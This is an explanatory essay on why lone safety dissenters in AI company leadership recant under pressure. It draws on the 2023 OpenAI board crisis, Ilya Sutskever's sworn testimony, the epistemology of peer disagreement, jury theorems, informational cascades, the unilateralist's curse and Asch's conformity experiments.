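# Why lone safety dissenters in AI leadership groups recant under pressure, and which procedures help them hold out

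## What does it mean to recant, and what happened at OpenAI in 2023?

A small number of people decide how an AI company builds its systems and when it releases them. Occasionally one of them objects that a decision is unsafe, finds that nearly everyone else wants to go ahead, and withdraws the objection hours or days later. A dissenter is a member of a deciding group who opposes what most of the group wants. To recant is to withdraw a stated objection or reverse a vote, whether or not one has changed one's mind.

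Dissenters sometimes recant for reasons other than a loss of nerve. The majority may know something the dissenter does not, or she may see that pressing on would wreck what she is trying to protect. To outsiders, these cases look much like giving in to pressure.

The best-documented example in the industry comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday, Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director who had voted for the firing, announced that he regretted it. Altman had his job back within the week. Sutskever has since explained his actions twice under oath.

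### Who decides in an AI company

The chief executive runs the company day to day, deciding what to build, whom to hire and when to launch. The executive team includes the heads of research, technology, law and finance. They seldom vote. They argue their views and the chief executive decides, so an executive who keeps arguing after that is opposing their own boss.

The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. Directors have equal votes, but they often lack information, because most have other jobs and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because she was used to the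 board knowing little.

A safety committee is a group within a company or its board that reviews safety. Its members may be staff, as on the deployment safety board that reviewed OpenAI's new models before release in 2023, or directors, as on OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee. Some committees can stop a release, while others can only advise.

OpenAI had an unusual version of this arrangement. It began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, although investors, Microsoft above all, had put in billions of dollars. The directors' duty was therefore to the nonprofit's mission, and only indirectly to investors' returns. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles tasks in general better than people do, benefits all of humanity. In November 2023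 the board had six members. Three were employees: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Four kinds of change, two kinds of influence

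Suppose that on Monday a research chief opposes releasing a model, and on Thursday she tells a meeting that she supports it. She may still think the model is unsafe. Agreeing in public while disagreeing in private is called compliance.

She may instead have come to believe that the model is safe enough. A real change of private belief is called conversion. People can convert for poor reasons, such as getting tired of being the difficult one, or counting a weak argument nine times because nine colleagues repeated it from the same memo. When other people's views provide evidence that justifies the change, the conversion is a warranted update. If the engineer who ran the worrying test explains that a faulty script produced the result, the research chief ought to change her mind. A company whose dissenters never did so would be worse at safety.

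Or she may still think the release is wrong but stop fighting it, perhaps because she expects a more dangerous model next year and wants to have some standing left when it comes. This is strategic retreat, which means giving up a position one still thinks is right because holding it now seems to do more harm than good.

Compliance and strategic retreat are easy to confuse because neither changes the dissenter's private belief. But a strategic retreat doesn't require pretence. The research chief can say openly that she still disagrees and is standing aside. If she instead claims to agree, her retreat is also compliance. A strategic retreat differs from merely giving in because of the reason behind it, and people misreport their reasons, sometimes to themselves. They can mistake fear of losing friends or salary for concern about the institution.

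Two kinds of influence produce these changes. Normative influence works through the wish to be accepted or to avoid punishment, and informational influence works through treating other people's views as evidence. Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce conversion, but there are exceptions. A strategic retreat may owe little to either, because the dissenter may be responding to what the others are about to do. If half the engineers will resign on Friday unless she gives way, she has to reckon with that whether or not she cares what they think of her and whether or not they are right.

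A person can stop believing that removing a chief executive now will do more good than harm and still believe that he misleads the board, or the reverse. Much of the confusion about Sutskever comes from treating these beliefs as one.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a long time before he told the board. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports his testimony that he had thought about taking action for at least a year. In a deposition (a sworn interview before trial) on October 1, 2025, he said he had been waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, which gave him his chance.

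Sutskever revealed little of his thinking that year. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that portrayed Anthropic, a rival company, more favorably on safety than OpenAI. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He said in his deposition that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had "at least at one point" expressed support for it. Weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

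The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence after hearing his complaints about Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He left Altman out because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired.

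On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's four other directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) reported that Murati would serve as interim chief executive. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) includes court notes of Altman's account. He said that the directors refused to go into their reasons, that he warned them announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop. Sutskever had not thought that employees would "feel strongly either way".

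Over the weekend people began to quit, and Altman, working from Brockman's house, talked with directors by phone about coming back. Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of those two days and did not at first know of Microsoft's plans. But he did hear from the executives in person, at a meeting where they warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He said in the deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

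The four directors also disagreed about what should come next. On the Saturday or Sunday, they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, but he recalled that the other three were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. So for a day or so he was alone even among the people who had voted with him. The talks collapsed almost at once over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

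By Monday morning, November 20, more than 500 of some 700 employees had signed an open letter to the board, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. The total later passed 700, nearly the whole staff. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and had produced no evidence against Altman. They threatened to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary unless every director resigned. Microsoft had promised a job there to anyone who wanted one, which made the threat more credible because employees could carry it out with little harm to themselves. OpenAI would then have lost nearly everyone who knew how to build its models.

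Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, so Sutskever was demanding his own resignation from the board. He also posted a statement that said, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He said he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite it.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept a seat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two, as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported from the courtroom in May 2026. Nadella described the input as suggestions.

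### Sutskever's explanation under oath

Both of Sutskever's sworn accounts come from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Musk contended that OpenAI had given up its charitable mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. The suit had little to do with Sutskever's reversal, but its lawyers could require people to answer questions about November 2023.

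Only part of the 2025 deposition is public. The posted transcript skips from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Just before one of these gaps, Musk's lawyer asked why the board had agreed to resign and restore Altman. Sutskever asked whether the question was about the board's reasons or his own. The lawyer said he would begin with the board's, and the text stops before Sutskever answers.

Sutskever gave his own explanation for the reversal at trial on May 11, 2026, when he told the jury, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* and several other outlets reported the testimony. According to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*, he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in the last seconds of an American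 football game. He said he had put his life into OpenAI and did not want to see it destroyed.

In the deposition, Musk's lawyer had suggested a less flattering explanation, asking Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his equity on the Saturday after the firing. "I was not concerned," he answered. His own lawyer told him not to say what the shares were worth, but at trial their value was given as about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026. His denial deserves only some weight. Few people would say under oath that they had changed a vote for money, and the company's fall would have wiped out his shares, so fear for OpenAI and fear for his wealth would have pushed him the same way. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. However, a witness trying to protect his investment would have been unlikely to repeat in open court that the company's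 chief executive lied.

Sutskever still defended the reasons for the firing. He told the jury that he had supported it because a company whose executives lack correct information cannot reach "any grand goal". But he criticised the board's process, which he said was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". At trial he added that they had taken poor legal advice.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever also conceded that much of the memo rested on what Murati had told him. He had not checked it with the other people involved, though the memo named several of them as worth talking to. "It didn't occur to me," he said. One item concerned whether Altman had tried to keep GPT-4 Turbo from going before the deployment safety board. Sutskever admitted that he had only thought he knew Altman's position. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view,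 he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

That weakness in the memo probably mattered during the weekend, when staff and executives were demanding reasons. The directors had mostly second-hand reports from a colleague who had by then switched sides.

### Helen Toner and Mira Murati

Toner sat through the same meetings and heard the same warnings, but she also faced a direct legal threat. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, recounted Toner's interview with the Wall Street Journal. A lawyer for OpenAI told Toner that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duty, a director's legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for the organisation, if she did not resign at once. Toner called the warning an intimidation tactic. She held that, because she served a nonprofit with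 a mission, even the destruction of the company might "align with the mission".

The board collectively accepted the deal that brought Altman back, and Toner gave up her seat under it. But accepting defeat in a vote or a negotiation is different from disowning one's reasons, and Toner withdrew nothing. Weeks later she was defending the decision to remove him in the press, and in video testimony that the jury watched in May 2026 she repeated the grounds for it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern, which concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

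Toner may have had more resolve than Sutskever, but their situations differed, so the comparison is rough. She held no shares, lived in Washington at least part of the time and did not work beside the people who signed the letter. He had helped to build the company and led its research. They also disagreed about a question of value, namely how much OpenAI's survival mattered for its mission. Someone who places little value on the company's survival has little reason to back down when others threaten it.

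Murati's part is harder to classify. In a video deposition that the court heard on May 6, 2026, she said that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account and Altman's did not match, and made sure that the model went through the board anyway. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she replied "Not always". Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

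But Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return. She told the court that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quoted her as saying that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said her complaints were about management. If that was always her view, she did not recant, because a person can give a colleague evidence of a boss's faults without wanting the boss removed. Sutskever remembered long conversations with her about Altman's leadership and seems to have thought she was an ally. He may have misread her, or she may have changed her mind.

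In the safety board episode, she dissented by using an existing review procedure, and the model went through it. She never had to win an argument with Altman, and this left her with nothing to take back.

### Which kind of change fits Sutskever?

Sutskever seems not to have changed his mind about whether Altman was fit to lead. He said in 2025 that the memo had stated his view at the time, and in 2026 he defended the reasoning behind the firing. This is evidence against conversion, and so against the idea that good reasons changed his mind about the main charge.

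He did change his mind about whether firing Altman would help OpenAI, and with good reason. He had expected the staff to be indifferent, but they revolted. Anyone who learns that a decision will drive away most of a company's employees should reconsider what it will achieve. He then made a strategic retreat, voting to bring Altman back because the alternative looked worse, though he still thought Altman should not lead.

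His promise on the Monday to "reunite the company" fits this reading. He wrote it before any lawyer had a reason to ask about his fear, and it suggests the same fear he described to the jury two and a half years later. His dislike of the Anthropic merger fits too, since it made the other way out of the crisis unattractive to him but not to Toner.

Two pieces of evidence fit strategic retreat less well. First, a person in strategic retreat can say that he still holds his view, but Sutskever did not. He expressed outright regret for his participation and signed a letter calling the directors incompetent. To that extent he was also complying, although there is an innocent explanation, because asking the staff to stay while telling them that Altman had misled the board would hardly have calmed them. Second, in his farewell post of May 2024, reprinted in Fortune (2024), he said he was "confident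 that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and other leaders. Taken literally, that is conversion, but it fits so badly with his later testimony that he was more likely being courteous, or perhaps cautious as a departing shareholder.

Strategic retreat therefore best describes Sutskever's reversal, with compliance in the public wording, and about two-to-one confidence in this reading seems fair. He was certainly under normative pressure too, since many of the signatories were his close colleagues, and Brockman had described the two of them as "joined at the hip" before the firing. Nobody, including Sutskever, can be sure how much of his fear for the company was fear of being the man who had destroyed it. The missing pages of the deposition, or his messages from that weekend, could change that estimate.

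The case is also an imperfect example of a lone safety dissenter. Toner told the Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, and denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Safety still played some part. A 2026 news report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, listed the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing, and directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. But no one on the board was voting against a particular release, and a dispute over whether to launch one model might go quite differently from a dispute over who runs the company.

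Sutskever was in the majority on the board. Four of the six directors backed the firing, and it was valid. But the four were a minority in the larger group that turned out to matter, which included the staff, executives and investors. These people had no votes on the board, but they could dismantle the company. The directors' majority did not protect them from the pressures a lone objector faces. A procedure that protects a dissenter's vote but ignores that larger group would have done little for Sutskever.

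Whether the four were right about Altman is still disputed. OpenAI's later board rejected Toner's account, and Taylor testified in May 2026 that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members". That testimony concerns the board Taylor chaired and is only weak evidence of how Altman had treated the previous one. Taylor and Summers had overseen an outside law firm's investigation of the episode, but Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk, told the court she was concerned that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The trial did not settle the dispute, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute matters less for the classification than one might expect, because even if Sutskever was wrong about Altman, that was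 not why he gave way.

### Why quiet recanting leaves no record

Sam Altman's firing and the staff's response were public, but almost everything known about Sutskever's reversal came out only because Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and his lawyers questioned those involved. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would have only a one-line post expressing regret. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email, and outsiders can read parts of it only because a copy survived and became an exhibit. At the time of Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers had not received the companion memo about Greg Brockman, though Sutskever's lawyers had a copy.

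An ordinary case leaves a much smaller record. An executive who raises a worry on a call and drops it the next day has cast no vote. If a director objects in conversation and then joins a unanimous decision, the minutes will show her in favour, if they mention her at all. Confidentiality agreements and loyalty keep most such people quiet afterwards, and those who merely complied have the added reason that the truth is embarrassing. The record looks the same for those who changed their minds on good evidence.

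So nobody knows how often people who raise safety objections inside AI companies recant, or what share of those reversals are justified. The cases that become public are those that escalated, usually because the dissenter had real power and used it. Sutskever's year of waiting would have stayed unknown to the public if the board's membership had not changed. Most of what researchers know about the quieter, presumably more common cases comes from places where someone kept count, such as laboratories, jury rooms and the voting records of corporate boards in other industries.

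## When does a lone dissenter have good reason to give way?

How often dissenters recant is hard to interpret without some idea of when they should. If five colleagues disagree with a research chief, whether she should drop her objection depends on how much evidence their agreement provides. Philosophers and mathematicians who have studied this question have found that the number of colleagues usually matters less than how they came to agree.

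### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have seen the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about how far each peer should change their view on learning that the other has reached the opposite conclusion.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they have disagreed, each has been right about half the time. Christensen argues that both should treat the two figures as about equally likely. This is the equal-weight view, which says that a person should give a peer's judgment the same weight as her own.

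The best argument for giving way comes from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right each time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right in about seventy, and so was the better judge. Elga thinks it is absurd that she could learn this just by comparing her opinions with her friend's. He concludes that when they disagree, she should be as confident that she is right as she would have been beforehand that she would be right in such a disagreement.

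Under this rule, she can still take account of the circumstances. If she knows that her friend can't think clearly in hot weather and the day was hot, she can favour her own answer. Christensen likewise lets a diner dismiss a friend who says that each share is $450 when the whole bill is less than that. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. But the diner cannot argue that the friend must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes what is in dispute.

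Others defend a steadfast view, on which someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion. Kelly (2011) gives the best argument for it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Suppose one person is 80% confident of a hypothesis and another is 20% confident, and the evidence in fact makes the hypothesis unlikely. On the equal-weight view, both should move equally far, to 50%, although one of them had read the evidence correctly. Only their two opinions count, not the evidence itself. Kelly adds a case in which the evidence supports 30% confidence but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal-weight view, they become perfectly reasonable once they meet and settle on 80%.

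Kelly holds that the original evidence and other people's reactions to it both count, and that the balance depends on how much there is of each. Even a person who is right, then, should not ignore everyone else. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to her colleagues separately, and each of them rejects it. She should become less certain, even though the proof is sound, because she now has reason to suspect a mistake she can't see.

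Elga and Kelly differ mainly over whether people who reason well can tell that they have done so. Kelly thinks they partly can. Elga replies that comparing verdicts gives neither person evidence about who reasoned better, even when one of them did. Elga's view seems stronger for judgment calls. An executive who has misread ambiguous test results usually feels as sure as one who has read them correctly, and Kelly accepts that the two can feel the same. Kelly is more persuasive when the evidence is strong and people can check it again. For example, an engineer who can reproduce a model's failure on demand should not average her opinion with a colleague's hunch.

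Many philosophers reject the equal-weight view, so anyone who holds it seems obliged to doubt it, as Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013). Christensen admitted in an interview with the site 3:16 AM that he was less confident in his position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists shared it, and that he suspected he was still more confident than the view allowed.

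Colleagues in a company are often not peers in Kelly's sense, which requires them to match in both general ability and exposure to the relevant evidence. The dissenter may have run a test that nobody else has looked at, or a colleague may know about a fix she hasn't heard of. They should share what they know before anyone asks who ought to defer. If they still disagree, it matters how much weight five people's agreement deserves.

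### When a majority counts for less than its number

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the jury theorem. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than one member, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. This is a serious reason for a dissenter to doubt herself. Christensen makes the same point with a diner whose answer differs from that of 17 expert mental calculators. He argues that it would be grossly irrational for the diner to stay as confident as before, even if he happened to be right.

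The theorem depends on independence, which here means that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Colleagues who have never discussed the matter can still fail this condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret voting is not enough to ensure independence. It stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have heard the same witnesses or learned the same methods.

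Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, think that many expert panels, like the juries they model, share a single body of evidence. Extra jurors can catch a misreading of that evidence, but they can't help when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. A larger jury would only be more certain to convict him. Similarly, if a set of safety tests never checks for a dangerous behaviour, the results will mislead six reviewers as much as one.

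A powerful colleague can do similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the theorem in which each voter has some chance of following an opinion leader. If p is the chance that a voter judging alone is right, a very large group is almost certain to be right only if the chance of following stays below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%. So if such executives each have a one-in-three chance of echoing the chief executive, adding more of them will not make the majority reliable when the chief executive is wrong.

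People can also lose their independence by speaking in turn, even if nobody is deferring to rank. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade, in which a person does best to copy those who went before her, whatever her own information suggests. Imagine colleagues going round a table, each with separate evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first two have evidence of safety and say "safe". The third has evidence of danger, but two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she sensibly says "safe". The fourth realises that she would have said "safe" either way, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did. Everyone after him says "safe" too, and the table's agreement rests on two people's evidence.

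The later speakers are responding to informational influence, and no one is timid or dishonest, but the group still ignores most of what its members know. If the system is dangerous, the first two speakers will both misjudge it 9% of the time, and the rest will then follow them. Bikhchandani and colleagues think that cascades explain both why people conform and why mass behaviour is fragile. Because so little evidence supports the agreement, one person with stronger evidence can reasonably break it.

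Shared incentives also weaken the evidence a majority provides. The strength of a colleague's approval as evidence depends on how much more often he approves safe systems than dangerous ones. Suppose that a colleague whose bonus depends on the launch says "safe" about 95% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones. His approval is very weak evidence, because he would probably have approved a dangerous system too. Even if five such colleagues looked at the system separately, their approvals together would provide about as much evidence as that of one unbiased colleague who is right 70% of the time.

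### The same five colleagues, counted differently

A dissenter can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a system is as likely to be dangerous as safe before anyone examines it. The dissenter runs a test that is 90% reliable, meaning it flags 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the test flags this system. A dangerous system is nine times as likely to be flagged as a safe one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The flag therefore moves the odds of danger from even to 9 to 1, a 90% chance.

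Five colleagues tell her that the system is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, so each is 7/3 times as likely to say "safe" when the system is safe as when it is dangerous. If the five judged independently, she can multiply these ratios, and (7/3)^5 is about 69. She was 90% sure of danger, which is odds of 9 to 1. Her colleagues' judgments would change the odds to 9 to 69, a chance of about 12%, so she should now think that the system is probably safe.

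But if all five rely on a single report that is right 70% of the time, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 7/3, and the chance of danger is still about 79%. The table also includes the cascade and the bonus.

| How the five colleagues came to say "safe" | Combined ratio in favour of safety | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 69 | 12% |
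| They spoke in turn, and only the first two relied on their own evidence | 5.4 | 62% |
| All relied on one report | 2.3 | 79% |
| Each looked separately, but all had a strong incentive to say "safe" | 2.4 | 79% |

The five people say the same thing in every row, so a dissenter who knows only that she is outnumbered five to one can't tell whether her chance of being right is 12% or 79%. She should find out how they reached their view before she decides whether to change hers.

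The calculation assumes that her test is separate from whatever her colleagues relied on, and that it is 90% reliable. People tend to overestimate their own reliability, and the result is sensitive to that figure. At 75%, her ratio is 3, and five independent colleagues would bring the chance of danger down to about 4%.

### When belief and vote come apart

A dissenter who now thinks she was probably wrong may still be right to vote for delay, because the vote also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system does 100 units of harm, and that delay does 5 units of harm but prevents the larger harm. At a 12% chance of danger, release has an expected harm of about 12 units, more than twice that of delay. Delay is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. With these figures, it would take seven independent colleagues disagreeing with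 her, not five, to bring her estimate below 5%.

A lone dissenter can consistently say, "You have persuaded me that it's probably safe, and I still vote to delay." She has good reason to change her belief but not her vote. A dissenter who doesn't separate belief from vote may recant out of honesty, because she thinks admitting a mistake about the risk means withdrawing her objection. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, reversed his vote, apparently without changing his mind about Sam Altman.

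The result depends on the costs. At a 12% chance of danger, delay is worthwhile only if the harm is at least about nine times the cost of waiting. If delay only sometimes leads the team to find and fix the problem, it must do so at least 43% of the time to be worthwhile. Delay might also have safety costs, for example if a less careful competitor would release first.

Colleagues' opinions are weaker evidence about these costs than about the system. The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. "We can't afford a month's delay" may be a forecast about a competitor's launch, in which case the finance chief probably knows more than the dissenter. But it may also express a preference about how much risk to impose on outsiders for the company's benefit. Five people agreeing on that preference is weak evidence that it is right, particularly if all five own company stock.

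### The unilateralist's curse

A dissenter might accept all of this and still think she should defer. The best case for deference is in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

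Everyone in the example wants what is best for the world, but any of them can act alone, so whoever is most optimistic about publishing in effect makes the decision. Bostrom and colleagues model this by giving each person an estimate equal to the action's true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is one unit below zero and a typical error is also one unit. One person judging alone will wrongly think the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one does so is about 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

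"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which people should become less willing to act alone when any one of several people could do so. One way is to demand a larger margin. In the paper's model, a person should act only if the apparent value exceeds 0.54 when two people are able to act, or 1 when four are. Another way is to hold a majority vote and accept its result, even if one still thinks it is mistaken. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

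Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to people who can block a project, where the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed. If any one member can stop a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and good projects will fail too often. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. This seems to count against a lone safety dissenter, who may be the one person in the room who overestimates the danger.

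But the unilateralist's curse arises only when one person can act, or block action, whatever the others want, and a lone vote for delay does neither in a body that decides by majority. By voting, the dissenter is already using the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. They explain that a majority vote works because it follows the middle estimate and so is robust to extreme ones. For that to happen, members have to vote according to their own estimates. If several members vote with the expected majority out of modesty, the group loses the information that made voting useful. Under the principle of conformity, the dissenter should therefore vote for delay if that is her considered judgment, and then accept losing.

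The curse applies much more strongly to a dissenter who leaks confidential test results, or who sits on a safety committee where any single member can stop a release. If five members each hold a veto, and each judges a good project with the errors described above, at least one of them will block it 58% of the time. Requiring two members to agree to block it would cut this to 18%. A member with a veto should therefore ask how likely danger is, given that everyone else thinks the system safe. But the 12% in the worked example is already that probability, because it takes account of all five of her colleagues. If she then deferred merely because she was alone, she would be making the same correction twice. Bostrom and colleagues might reply that they favour simple rules because few people do such calculations well.

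The argument can also count against release. If several AI companies could each release a dangerous capability, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, no matter how many people can veto a release at the other companies.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a doubt about their own principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this historical record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures, which is plausible but hard to check. They also concede that conformity would make things worse in a group that already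 leans against acting alone. This matters for a lone executive in a meeting, who is probably already under pressure to agree. The curse is therefore a good reason for her to be cautious about leaking or vetoing, but a poor reason to change her vote.

### Questions for a dissenter who is about to give way

People who are yielding can usually find an argument for it, so a dissenter can't rely on whether her reasons sound good. She is less likely to fool herself if she asks more specific questions.

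- What do I know now that I didn't know this morning? A new test result, a fix, or a flaw in her own experiment would justify an update. If all she can name is the number of people who disagree, the next two questions matter most.
- How many separate pieces of evidence do my colleagues have? She can ask each of them what they looked at themselves and what they thought before the meeting started.
- Would they have said the same thing if the system were dangerous? A colleague who has opposed a launch before, or who loses by this one, is worth several who approve everything.
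- Before the meeting, how likely would I have thought it that I was the one in error if all five disagreed with me? This is Elga's test. It is easier to apply if she wrote the figure down at the time, and it works in both directions, since a low figure gives her no licence to dig in if the colleagues turn out to have excellent evidence that she hadn't expected.
- Have I changed my mind about the danger, about the costs, or only about the vote? If the danger has fallen from 90% to 12% and her threshold is 5%, her vote should stay where it is.
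- Would I say this to someone outside the company who had no stake in the decision? If she would still tell that person that the release is wrong, she hasn't changed her mind. If she calls her change of vote a strategic retreat, she should be able to name what it protects.
- Am I fit to judge this now? Christensen describes a doctor who learns, just after working out a patient's dose, that he has taken a drug that distorts such judgments in 99% of people. He ought to have someone else check the dose, even if he is one of the lucky few and got it right. A dissenter in the sixth hour of an argument is in a milder version of his position. Her original objection may be unreliable by then, but so is her sudden sense that the others have been right all along, and a night's sleep costs less than either mistake.

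## How does a group get a lone member to give way?

A dissenter usually decides in the meeting itself whether the others are right, while they look on. Since the 1950s, psychologists have imitated this situation by putting one unsuspecting person among several others who have secretly agreed to contradict him. In a real dispute, the dissenter finds out that she is alone, hears the others' arguments and becomes unpopular more or less at once. Experimenters can apply these pressures separately and see the effect of each.

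### Finding out that one is alone

Many people give way when everyone else in a group disagrees with them, even if nobody argues or gets angry. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male students at three American colleges. Each thought he had joined an eyesight test with seven to nine other volunteers, but the others were secretly working for the experimenter. The experimenter put up a card with a single line and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of three lines on another card had the same length. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by between three-quarters of an inch and an inch and three-quarters. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

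When 37 students wrote down their answers separately, they got these comparisons wrong less than 1% of the time. In the group, subjects gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of the rounds in which the others did. Of the 123 subjects, 29 (24%) never went along with the group, and about 27% went along on eight or more of those 12 rounds.

Asch told his confederates not to dispute the subject's answers, look straight at him or act surprised. A chief executive who goes round the table and gets five calm approvals before asking the research chief creates a similar situation, even if everyone is courteous.

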